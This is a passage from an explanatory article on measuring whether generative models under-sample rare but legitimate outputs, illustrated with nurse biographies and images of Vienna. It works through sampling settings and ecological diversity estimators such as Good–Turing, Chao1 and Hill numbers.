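# Measuring whether generative models under-sample rare but legitimate outputs

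## What does it mean for a model to under-sample a rare output?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new text, images or other material. It under-samples a rare output when it produces a legitimate kind of output less often than a stated comparator, such as a census, would suggest. For any given prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible output, and the user receives one random draw from this distribution. The distribution usually has a long tail of many outputs or categories that each have a low probability. A model can draw from parts of the tail too seldom, or never, even if everything it produces is good.

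A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a model's possible outputs as a tree whose branches are next tokens and whose leaves are finished texts. Each output is one path through the tree, so an early choice of branch affects everything after it. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model, for a love story about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman with a male partner. Once the opening words marked the nurse as a man, same-sex couples became more common. An output distribution is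 therefore always specific to a prompt and any part of the answer already written.

### A thousand nurses

Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 times to write a short biography of an American nurse. Men made up 12% of registered nurses in the *2022 National Sample Survey of Registered Nurses Snapshot* (2024). Native Americans and Alaska Natives made up 0.5% in 2024, according to the American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Workforce Fact Sheet*. A model that matched these shares would write about 120 biographies of men and about 5 of Native American or Alaska Native nurses.

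Now suppose the batch contains 30 men and no Native American or Alaska Native nurses. These counts are too low, even though every biography may be flawless. A reviewer who reads the biographies one at a time has no reason to reject any of them, because a biography of a white woman who works in a hospital in Ohio is a good answer to the prompt.

Chance does not explain the shortage of men. At a true rate of 12%, the expected count in 1,000 draws is 120 with a standard deviation of about 10, so a count of 30 is nearly nine standard deviations too low. For the empty category, the answer depends on sample size. At a true rate of 0.5%, a batch of 1,000 would contain no such nurse about 0.7% of the time, but a batch of 100 would contain none about 61% of the time. Because absence from a small sample is weak evidence of absence from the distribution, statisticians estimate the missing mass, which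 is the probability that the next output belongs to a category not yet seen.

The usual ways of grading models miss all this. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, point out that human raters normally judge texts singly or in pairs, so that diversity never enters the score. They borrow two measures from image generation. Write P for the reference distribution and Q for the model's, and let the support of a distribution be the set of outputs with a probability above zero:

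$$\text{Precision} = Q(\text{Supp}(P)), \qquad \text{Recall} = P(\text{Supp}(Q))$$

Precision is the share of the model's outputs that fall within the range of the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that falls within the range of the model. A model can have perfect precision but poor recall. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) gives the extreme case of an image generator that learned from pictures of many animals but produces only new pictures of cats.

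### Shares that shrink and categories that vanish

The nurse batch shows two different kinds of loss. The share of men fell from 12% to 3%, while Native American and Alaska Native nurses are missing entirely.

Ecologists, who face the same problem when they count animals and plants, distinguish richness, the number of categories present, from evenness, how equally the outputs are spread over those categories. When the share of men shrinks, richness stays at two genders and evenness drops. When the Native American and Alaska Native category vanishes, richness on the fact sheet's list of racial groups drops from seven to six, but evenness hardly changes because only half a percent of the outputs moves to other categories. A measure that responds to one loss may barely change with the other. Recall, as defined above, for example, stays at 100% for gender as long as the share of men is above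 zero, and drops only to 99.5% when the smaller group disappears. Hill numbers, a family of measures from ecology, let the analyst choose how much weight rare categories get.

The real workforce is very uneven, so a low evenness value is not a sign of a fault until it has been compared with the value for a reference population.

Under-sampling does little harm to a person who wants a single biography, but it matters when people use many outputs together. If a company trains a second model on thousands of synthetic staff records, that model learns from data with too few rare cases. Researchers who simulate a population with generated personas face the same problem, which is why *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares such personas with US labour statistics for 41 occupations. Generated pictures can also shape viewers' beliefs about who does a job. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), six text-to-image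 models produced only female nurses. Under-sampling can also limit access to less common knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys weak performance on rare diseases, local statutes and small languages, though a model may fail there because it never learned the fact rather than because it seldom produces it.

### Where the probabilities come from

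Training sets the output distribution in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. All later training is fine-tuning, which comes in three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to shift probability towards the preferred one. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

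Most companies release only the finished model, so it is hard to tell at which stage a rare output became less frequent. OLMo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted the base model and the version after each of the three stages for stories about workers in 15 occupations. Any difference in the counts between two consecutive versions points to the stage between them.

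### How sampling settings cut the tail

Rare outputs can also disappear after training. Software between the model and the user usually alters the probabilities before each draw, and two settings matter most.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. If $u_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $t$ is the temperature, the token's probability becomes

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

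At $t=1$ the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Below 1, likely tokens gain and unlikely ones lose, but none reaches zero.

Top-p truncation can reduce a token's probability to zero. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The software keeps the most probable tokens, in descending order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. It then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual threshold. When software combines temperature and top-p, it applies temperature first, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

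Take the point in a biography where the text names the nurse's workplace, and suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has four options.

| Workplace | Model's own probability | Top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 70% | 71.4% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Clinic | 18% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| School | 10% | 10.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Ship | 2% | 0% | 0.08% | 0% |

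Hospital and clinic add up to 88%, which is below the threshold. School brings the total to 98%, which is above it, so no more options are added to the list. The ship's nurse should appear in about 20 of every 1,000 biographies but now never appears, even though the model hasn't been retrained and still assigns that option a 2% probability. A threshold of 0.95 gives the same result.

Sampling settings can eliminate even an attribute with a 12% share. Suppose a model is describing a nurse, and it gives the next word an 88% chance of being "She" and a 12% chance of being "He", matching the real shares. At a temperature of 1, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps both words. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces "He" to 5.5% and raises "She" above the threshold, so top-p removes "He" and every nurse is female. The effect is weaker in real text, where a first name or a mention of fatherhood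 can also identify a nurse as male.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much truncation removes in practice by running human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and checking whether each token the writer chose would still have been available. Top-p 0.9 excluded about 8% of the human choices, and top-p 0.95 excluded about 4%. The excluded share closely tracked the probability that the rule had removed, so a more accurate model would probably not close the gap by itself. These figures are for single tokens and, as Garcés Arias and colleagues caution, do not determine how many whole passages, let alone kinds of nurse, become unreachable.

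### Which rare outputs count

Truncation is meant to prevent incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was incoherent. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. Much of the tail is rubbish, but the correct token for a rare fact is often there too, as Badhe and colleagues note, and a cutoff based on probability alone cannot distinguish them.

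Measuring under-sampling requires first judging which outputs are legitimate. An output is legitimate if it is correct or acceptable for the prompt, however rare it is. A biography of a nurse on a ship is legitimate, but one in which the nurse qualifies at the age of four is an error, and a model that stops producing it has improved. Legitimacy depends on the prompt as much as on the facts. A male nurse is a legitimate answer if the prompt asks for a nurse, but a mistake if it asks for a female nurse. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) makes the general point that the task determines whether variation is welcome. Some prompts have no rare legitimate outputs. A question about the capital of France has one right answer, so a model should concentrate its probability on that answer.

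Dhingra also separates erasure, where a group is statistically invisible across a model's outputs, from stereotyping, where the group appears but in a reductive role. Under-sampling concerns erasure and its milder forms. If a batch has 120 male nurses and every one is a gruff former soldier, it has enough men but still portrays them badly. This is partly under-sampling within the group, since male nurses with other histories are missing. But a demeaning description is demeaning at any frequency, so under-sampling doesn't account for the whole problem.

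### Too rare compared with what?

Whether a model produces an output too rarely depends on the comparator, the distribution against which its outputs are compared. "The real world" is not a precise enough comparator, because the figures vary by source and year. Men made up 12% of US registered nurses in the 2022 survey, 10.4% in AACN's figures for 2024, and 12.7% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages for 2025. Depending on which figure is used, a representative set of 1,000 nurse biographies would include between 104 and 127 men.

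Other comparators differ more widely. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites a cross-country panel of feature films in which 77.8% of nurses were women and about 22% were men. A model that produced 150 men among 1,000 nurses would over-sample men relative to the workforce but under-sample them relative to the films. Peale and colleagues use the training data as the comparator, and require the probability of each group to stay close to its share of the distinct examples seen so far. In studies of fine-tuning, the natural comparator is the base model.

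None of these comparisons establishes how often a male nurse ought to appear. A comparator becomes a target only when someone adopts it, for stated reasons, as the standard the outputs should meet. The film panel is a usable comparator, but few people would want it as a target. Three possible targets have serious arguments behind them. The first is frequency in the world, which would mean about 120 men and 5 Native American or Alaska Native nurses. The second is the mix that suits the user's request, which depends on what the biographies are for. Realistic staff records for a hospital in Alaska need a different mix from a set of characters meant to be as unlike each other as possible. The third is equal coverage of all categories, which would mean 500 men and, across the fact sheet's seven racial groups, about 143 Native American or Alaska Native nurses. A batch with 120 men would match the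 workforce but fall 380 men short of equal coverage.

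## How can one estimate what a sample has not shown?

To compare a model with any comparator, an analyst sorts a sample of outputs into categories and counts the outputs in each. Most of the rarest categories will be absent from the sample, so the raw counts understate the variety of the output distribution. Since the 1940s, ecologists and statisticians have developed estimators for this problem that use only the counts. These estimators also work for generated text because they don't rely on facts about animals. In place of a species, the analyst uses a category of output, such as an attribute value or a cluster of answers with the same meaning.

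*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes an open-weight language model that answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. The answers form six clusters: Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Each cluster counts as a species. A species that occurs exactly once is a singleton, and one that occurs exactly twice is a doubleton. If $n$ is the sample size and $f_k$ is the number of species that occur exactly $k$ times, this sample has $n=15$, $f_1=3$, $f_2=2$ and $f_8=1$.

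Iran and Russia are bad answers to the question. The estimators treat them like any other species, so an analyst who cares only about legitimate outputs has to remove such errors first. Keeping them in makes the figures below comparable with the published ones.

### Hill numbers

Hill numbers, which let the analyst choose how much weight rare species get, include richness as a special case. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, trace their first use in ecology to MacArthur in 1965 and their full development to Hill in 1973. If $p_i$ is the share of species $i$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

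$${}^{q}D = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At order 0, every $p_i^0$ equals 1, so the sum simply counts the species and gives 6 for the oil sample.

The Hill number of order 2 is the inverse of $\sum p_i^2$, the probability that two answers picked at random, with replacement, belong to the same cluster. For the oil sample, this probability is $(64+4+4+1+1+1)/225$, or one third, so the Hill number is 3.0.

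Order 1 needs more care because the exponent $1/(1-q)$ is undefined there. Xu, Böttcher and Chou (2019), in *Diversity in Biology*, derive the limit as $q$ approaches 1, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$${}^{1}D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The entropy of the oil sample is 1.414, so the Hill number of order 1 is about 4.1.

All three figures are effective numbers of species. A value of 4.1 means that the sample is as diverse, by that measure, as one divided equally among 4.1 clusters. This makes ratios between values meaningful. If two models have no answers in common and each has a Hill number of 3, an equal mixture of their outputs has a Hill number of 6. Entropy does not double in this way, so a 10% fall in entropy is hard to interpret.

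The drop from 6 to 3.0 as the order rises indicates unevenness, since six equally common clusters would score 6 at every order. Xu and colleagues also give a direct index of evenness, the entropy divided by the logarithm of richness. It is 0.79 for the oil sample, where 1 would mean equal shares.

The choice of order can change which of two populations counts as more diverse. Chao and colleagues compare spiders from forest plots where researchers had felled and removed the hemlock trees with spiders from plots where they had left the dying trees standing. The felled plots yielded 37 species and the others 26. At order 2, however, the felled plots scored 6.8 and the others 7.8, because one species made up over a third of the spiders in the felled plots. Chao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting at least orders 0, 1 and 2. Order 0 is the hardest of the three to estimate, but it matters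 most for a study of under-sampling, since a model could lose dozens of rare answers while its order-2 figure hardly moved.

Observed Hill numbers tend to be too low because the sample omits some species, and the bias shrinks as the order rises. The corrections that Chao and colleagues recommend raise the order-1 figure from 4.1 to about 5.5, but the order-2 figure only from 3.0 to 3.5. The order-2 correction excludes pairs in which an answer is paired with itself. Of the remaining 210 ordered pairs, 60 match, which gives 210/60 = 3.5.

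### The chance that the next answer is new

The missing mass, or the probability that the next output belongs to an unseen species, seems impossible to estimate, because the sample has no data on those species. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed that the singletons supply the answer:

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Good credited the central formula to Alan Turing, who had suggested it several years earlier with an intuitive argument. It is now called the Good–Turing estimator.

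The estimate works because an answer that is alone in its cluster would have been new if it had come last. Russia, Qatar and Iraq are the three such answers among the 15. If the draws are independent, any of the 15 could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last answer was new is about 3 in 15, or 0.20. If $p_i$ is now the model's true probability for species $i$, the expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and the expected missing mass after $n$ draws is $\sum p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$. Each term in the second sum has one extra factor of $1-p_i$, which is close to 1 for the rare species that contribute most.

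So there is an estimated 20% chance that the model's sixteenth answer will be new, whether or not it names a country. The estimate requires no assumption about how many distinct answers are possible or how their frequencies are distributed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same singleton rate as a lower bound on a base model's rate of errors about arbitrary facts.

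Good's formula also estimates the combined probability of all species that occur $r$ times, as $(r+1)f_{r+1}/n$. With $r=0$, this estimates the missing mass. With $r=2$, it gives Iran and Kuwait a combined probability of zero, because no country occurs three times in the sample. Good advised smoothing the sequence $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ first to avoid this problem, but 15 answers give too short a sequence to smooth.

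### How many species are missing

A missing mass of 20% could belong to one common answer that happened not to come up, or to a thousand rare ones. Chao's 1984 estimator, known as Chao1, uses the doubletons to put a lower limit on the number:

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of species in the sample. The oil sample gives $6 + 9/4 = 8.25$, so at least about two of the model's clusters are missing from the sample. *Divergence Measures as Diversity Indices* (Abou-Moustafa, 2013) states the formula in this common form. A slightly more exact version multiplies the added term by $(n-1)/n$ and gives 8.10.

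The reasoning rests on three expected counts, for species that occur zero, one and two times:

$$E[f_0]=\sum_i(1-p_i)^n,\quad E[f_1]=\sum_i np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\quad E[f_2]=\sum_i\tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Applied to these expressions, it yields

$$E[f_0] \ \ge\ \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2E[f_2]}$$

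Intuitively, if many species appear once in the sample but few appear twice, the sample has only begun to reach the rare species, and many more must remain unseen. The lower bound equals the true number of species only when all species have the same probability. If there is a long tail of increasingly rare species, the true number can be far above the bound.

Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013) show in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* that the same sample can be consistent with very different numbers of unseen species. They started with a soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species and constructed three communities that could have produced it, with 10,000, 100,000 and one million species. In each community, the rare species together made up 0.5% of the individuals. All three had the same expected number of species at every sample size up to the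 actual one. No estimator that uses only the counts could distinguish them.

Even comparisons of richness can go wrong. In a simulation by Haegeman and colleagues, one community had one-twentieth as many species as another, yet Chao1 estimated that it had almost 10 times as many. The poorer community had more moderately rare species, which a sample can detect, while the richer one had a huge number of species too rare to appear in the sample. An analyst who compares a base model with its fine-tuned version could make the same mistake. Haegeman and colleagues recommend measuring diversity at orders 1 and 2, which they could estimate reliably. That is sound advice for overall diversity, but these orders give little weight to the rare outputs that matter in a study of under-sampling. Chao1 is still useful for such a study as long as the result is reported as a lower bound, such as "at least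 8".

### Coverage and fair comparisons

Sample coverage is the share of the model's future outputs that will belong to species already in the sample, or one minus the missing mass. It is much easier to estimate than richness, because a million species that together make up 0.5% of a population add a million to richness but can change coverage by at most half a percentage point.

The Good–Turing figure for the oil sample implies a coverage of 0.80. As the argument about the last answer shows, that figure strictly applies to a sample of 14. Chao and Jost adjusted it to the full sample, with a formula that Chao and colleagues reproduce:

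$$\hat{C}=1-A\,\hat{M}_0,\qquad A=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{2f_2}{f_1(n-1)}}$$

Here $\hat{M}_0$ is the Good–Turing estimate of 0.20, and the factor $A$ equals $42/46$, or 0.913, so coverage is about 0.82. In a sample of thousands, $A$ is usually so close to 1 that the adjustment makes no practical difference.

Coverage is especially useful for comparing samples. A larger sample nearly always contains more species, so raw counts favour whichever population the researcher sampled more heavily. The traditional remedy is rarefaction, which asks how many species a smaller random subsample would contain. If species $i$ occurs $X_i$ times, the expected number in a subsample of $m$ is

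$$\hat{S}(m)=S_{\text{obs}}-\sum_i \binom{n-X_i}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}$$

Each ratio is the chance that the subsample misses species $i$. A random 10 of the 15 oil answers would contain 4.8 clusters on average, and a random 5 would contain 3.1.

Equal sample sizes still do not make a fair comparison, because the same number of draws covers less of a diverse population than of a uniform one. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, reproduce beetle counts from two forest sites that illustrate the problem. The second-growth site yielded 140 species from 976 beetles, and the old-growth site yielded 112 species from 237. Estimated coverage is 93% for the first and 65% for the second. The conclusion depends heavily on the basis of comparison:

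| Basis of comparison | Second growth | Old growth |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 140 species | 112 species |
| Equal size, 237 beetles | about 70 | 112 |
| Equal coverage, 65% | about 31 | 112 |

The site with fewer species has the higher raw count. Rarefying the samples to equal size corrects the order but gives a ratio of only 1.6, compared with about 3.6 at equal coverage. Chao and colleagues favour equal coverage because it preserves the doubling property, which equal size generally does not. Under this property, a population twice as diverse as another also has twice the expected species count in the samples.

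The same thing happens with small sets of answers. Suppose a second, hypothetical model also answers the oil question 15 times and produces nine clusters, three with counts of 5, 2 and 2 and six singletons. At equal sample size, it has 1.5 times as many clusters as the first model. But its coverage is only about 62%, which the first model reaches with 5 answers, containing 3.1 clusters on average. At equal coverage, the second model therefore has almost three times as many clusters. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version on the same number of draws will tend to understate the loss of variety in the same way.

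### Forecasting what more draws would show

An analyst may also want to know whether drawing more outputs is worthwhile. The question goes back to the early 1940s, when the naturalist Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016, *Estimating the number of unseen species*). Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with an alternating sum of the counts, $118-74+44-24+\dots$, which comes to 75 new species.

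In general, if the new sample is $t$ times the size of the old one, the Good–Toulmin estimate of the number of new species is

$$\hat{U}(t)=f_1t-f_2t^2+f_3t^3-f_4t^4+\dots$$

To derive it, let $\lambda$ be the number of times a species should occur in the first sample. If occurrences follow a Poisson distribution, the species is absent from the first sample and present in the second with probability $e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda t})$. Expanding the bracket as a power series gives

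$$e^{-\lambda}\left(\lambda t-\frac{\lambda^2t^2}{2!}+\frac{\lambda^3t^3}{3!}-\dots\right)$$

The probability that a species occurs exactly $k$ times in the first sample is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. Summing this probability over all species gives the expected value of $f_k$, so each term equals $t^k$ times that expected value. The observed counts can then replace the expected ones.

For the oil sample, the series is $3t-2t^2-t^8$. It predicts 0.78 new clusters from five more answers ($t=1/3$) but $3-2-1=0$ from doubling the sample ($t=1$). That can't be right, because adding more answers can't reduce the expected number of new clusters. At $t=2$, the forecast is −258 new clusters.

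The high powers of $t$ shrink toward zero when $t$ is below 1, but above 1 they grow without limit and swamp the useful terms. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied the series to the works of Shakespeare, which contain 884,647 words, 31,534 of them different and 14,376 used only once. For a newly discovered body of work of the same size ($t = 1$), the series gave an estimate of 11,430 new words, with a standard deviation of 178, but they called it "useless" for $t$ above 1.

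Smoothing the series helps somewhat. For a hypothetical discovery ten times the size of Shakespeare's known works, Efron and Thisted estimated 45,188 new words from a smoothed series of nine terms, with a standard deviation of 3,994, but with 19 terms the standard deviation rose to 702,566. They settled on a lower bound of 35,000 for the number of words Shakespeare knew beyond those in the known works.

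Orlitsky and colleagues later proved that suitably smoothed versions work up to a value of $t$ proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and that no estimator can extend this range by more than a constant factor. Doubling the range of the forecast therefore requires squaring the sample size. Chao and colleagues offer a more conservative method that extrapolates along a curve towards the Chao1 estimate. It forecasts about 1.6 new clusters from 15 more oil answers and remains stable for larger numbers of additional answers, but they consider it reliable for richness only up to about double the original sample.

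All these forecasts assume that the new draws come from the same source as the old ones. Efron and Thisted warn that their result would fail if the newly discovered works consisted entirely of business letters. Changing a language model's prompt, temperature or version would likewise change the source.

### Why 15 answers are too few

Every estimate above depends on a handful of rare species. The oil sample has three singletons and two doubletons, so changing one answer can alter the estimates greatly. The table shows how they would change if one of the Saudi Arabia answers had named a new country, or if the single Russia answer had been Saudi Arabia.

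| Cluster sizes | Missing mass | Chao1 | Good–Toulmin, 15 more | Good–Toulmin, 30 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 (actual) | 0.20 | 8.25 | 0 | −258 |
| 7, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.27 | 11 | 3 | +128 |
| 9, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.13 | 6 | 1 | +508 |

Chao1 ranges from 6 to 11. The sign of the last column depends on whether the largest cluster has an even or odd number of answers, which is unrelated to how many countries the model has yet to name.

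The missing mass is the most stable of these estimates, but it is still very uncertain. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives its mean squared error as approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2E[f_2]}{n}+\frac{E[f_1]}{n}\left(1-\frac{E[f_1]}{n}\right)\right]$$

Substituting the observed counts for the expected ones gives a typical error of about 0.17 for the oil sample, nearly as large as the estimate of 0.20. The true missing mass could easily be 0.05 or 0.35.

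Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction for such cases. They define fragility, $F$, as the share of the observed species' total probability that belongs to singletons. When fragility is high, their method trusts the Good–Turing estimate less and pulls it towards 0.5, which they regard as the least committed value for a probability. On the log-odds scale, where $\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the corrected estimate is

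$$\text{logit}(\hat{M}^{\dagger})=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\text{logit}(\hat{M}_0),\qquad \alpha=100\,e^{-F}$$

The oil example uses $F = 0.53$, which makes $\alpha$ about 59 and multiplies the log-odds by 0.983. This moves the estimate from 0.200 to 0.2037. Since $F$ cannot exceed 1, the multiplier never falls below about 0.97, so even the most fragile sample would move an estimate of 0.200 only to 0.206. The correction is much smaller than a typical error of 0.17.

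Vipulanandan and colleagues report that their estimate is closer to the true missing mass, which they give as 0.21. This is weak support for the estimate, because they partly constructed the true distribution. They modelled the missing mass as 21 unseen answers with a probability of 1% each, and gave Saudi Arabia a true share of 22%. At that share, Saudi Arabia would appear in eight or more of 15 answers less than 1% of the time. The constructed distribution does show how loose the Chao1 bound can be, since it contains 27 clusters and Chao1 estimates 8.25.

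They apply the same correction to Good–Toulmin forecasts. For five more answers, their table lists 1.00 new cluster before correction and 1.02 after it, against an expected 1.03. However, 1.00 is only the first term of the series. The whole series gives 0.78, which the correction would raise to about 0.80.

Their larger tests, on synthetic distributions and on word counts from Shakespeare and Google Books, are better evidence. In these tests, the correction clearly beats several alternatives but hardly improves on plain Good–Turing. In one long-tailed population with samples of 25, a score combining average error with its spread was 0.271 for the corrected estimate and 0.272 for Good–Turing. The finding of fragility is more useful than the correction, because it gives analysts a reason not to rely on a sample dominated by singletons.

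For language models, the better remedy is to draw more outputs, which is usually much quicker than collecting more specimens in the field. By Skorski's worst-case formula, the typical error of the missing-mass estimate from $n$ draws is about $\sqrt{0.61/n}$, which is 0.20 for 15 draws, 0.08 for 100 and 0.025 for 1,000.

### When the rare attribute is known in advance

Many audits check whether a known attribute, such as a nurse being Native American, appears often enough. They do not need to estimate unknown species, so the calculation is much simpler.

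If an attribute's true share of the outputs is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For an attribute with a 1% share, 100 draws miss it 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires $0.99^n \le 0.05$, so $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99$, or 299 draws after rounding up.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the share when the attribute never appears. The largest share that would still leave a 5% chance of no sightings satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small shares, the limit is about $3/n$. If the attribute never appears in 100 draws, its share is probably below 3%, and if it never appears in 1,000, probably below 0.3%.

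Native Americans and Alaska Natives make up 0.5% of nurses. The limit for 1,000 biographies is below that share, so finding none of them in a batch of that size is good evidence of a shortfall. Finding none in a batch of 100 is not good evidence, because the limit for 100 is above 0.5%.

It takes far more draws to show that an attribute is too rare than to see it once. Suppose that the comparator says 1% and the model's true share is 0.5%. In 2,600 draws an accurate model would produce about 26 cases, with a standard deviation of 5, and this model would produce about 13, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The two ranges overlap only slightly at that point. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level would then detect the shortfall about 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation for the required sample, with $p_0$ as the comparator's share and $p_1$ as the model's,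 is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The numbers rise steeply as the attribute becomes rarer:

| Share in the comparator | Chance of absence from 100 draws at that share | Draws for a 95% chance of one sighting | Draws to detect a fall to half that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | under 0.001% | 24 | about 200 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 | about 2,600 |
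| 0.5% | 61% | 598 | about 5,200 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 | about 26,000 |

An audit with 200 outputs per prompt can detect whether a model halves the share of male nurses, but it has almost no power to detect the same halving for a group that makes up 0.5% of the profession.

These figures apply when the comparator's share is known exactly, which is a reasonable assumption for a large official survey. If the comparator is another model, such as the base model before fine-tuning, its share also has sampling error. Telling 0.5% from 1% then takes about 4,700 draws from each model.

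## What counts as one species of output, and when do the estimators mislead?

Generated text and images have no agreed categories like the species in biology, so the analyst has to define them before making any of these estimates. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to musical repertoires, treats the choice of species as a crucial step in using these methods outside biology.

The definition of a species can decide the result. A batch of 1,000 nurse biographies has two species if the analyst sorts by gender, perhaps twenty if by workplace, and 1,000 if every distinct wording is a species. With 1,000 singletons and no doubletons, estimated coverage is zero and Chao1 divides by zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a simpler estimator, which divides the number of observed clusters by Good–Turing coverage. It gives 7.5 for the oil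 sample, but it also divides by zero when every output is a singleton.

An analyst therefore needs a grouping rule to decide when two outputs are the same species and a validity rule to decide whether an output counts at all.

### Fixed labels and 30 pictures of Vienna

The simplest grouping rule gives each output a label from a list. It suits audits because the labels can match those of a census. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) applied it to pictures in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*. They gave the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" to five OpenAI image models, and to the language model GPT-4o working with an image model, in 30 separate sessions each. They labelled each picture with the landmark in its foreground, or marked it invalid if they could not identify a landmark of Vienna. The figures below come from the labels in their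 appendix and exclude the invalid pictures.

| Model | Valid pictures out of 30 | Different landmarks | Share showing St Stephen's Cathedral | Hill number of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 20 | 4 | 70% | 1.9 |
| DALL·E 3 | 27 | 3 | 81% | 1.5 |
| GPT Image 1 | 30 | 2 | 97% | 1.1 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 30 | 4 | 63% | 2.1 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 30 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o with an image model | 30 | 6 | 70% | 2.0 |

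One cathedral dominates every row. A sample of 30 pictures is large enough to show that but too small to reveal much about the tail, since a landmark with a 5% share would be missing from it about 21% of the time.

DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. Of their 60 rewritten prompts, 13 name the Danube before any other landmark, yet none of the 60 pictures has the river as its main landmark. Some variety may disappear between the text and the picture. The labelling rules could also explain part of the gap, because a prompt can mention the river first and still put a church in the foreground.

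The validity rule strongly affects both richness and the Chao1 estimate. Five of DALL·E 2's ten invalid pictures show landmarks of other cities, such as Milan Cathedral, and most of the others are mosaics or contain garbled lettering such as "VIEEN". If Liu and colleagues had kept the five landmarks, DALL·E 2's richness would have risen from 4 to 9, and its Chao1 estimate from 4.5 to 27. Each of the five buildings appears only once, and the Chao1 estimate depends heavily on such singletons. Errors are often singletons because outputs can be wrong in many different ways.

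The ranking also depends on how invalid pictures are counted. Liu and colleagues report that DALL·E 2, the oldest model, has the highest Hill numbers above an order of about 1. Counting the ten invalid pictures as a separate category reproduces this result from their labels and raises DALL·E 2's order-2 figure from 1.9 to 2.9. Among valid pictures alone, the newest model, GPT Image 1.5, ranks first.

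Fixed labels treat all categories as equally different, although two baroque churches have more in common than a church and an opera house. Liu and colleagues therefore also use the Leinster–Cobbold number, which extends the Hill number with a similarity $z_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each pair of categories. At order 2 it is

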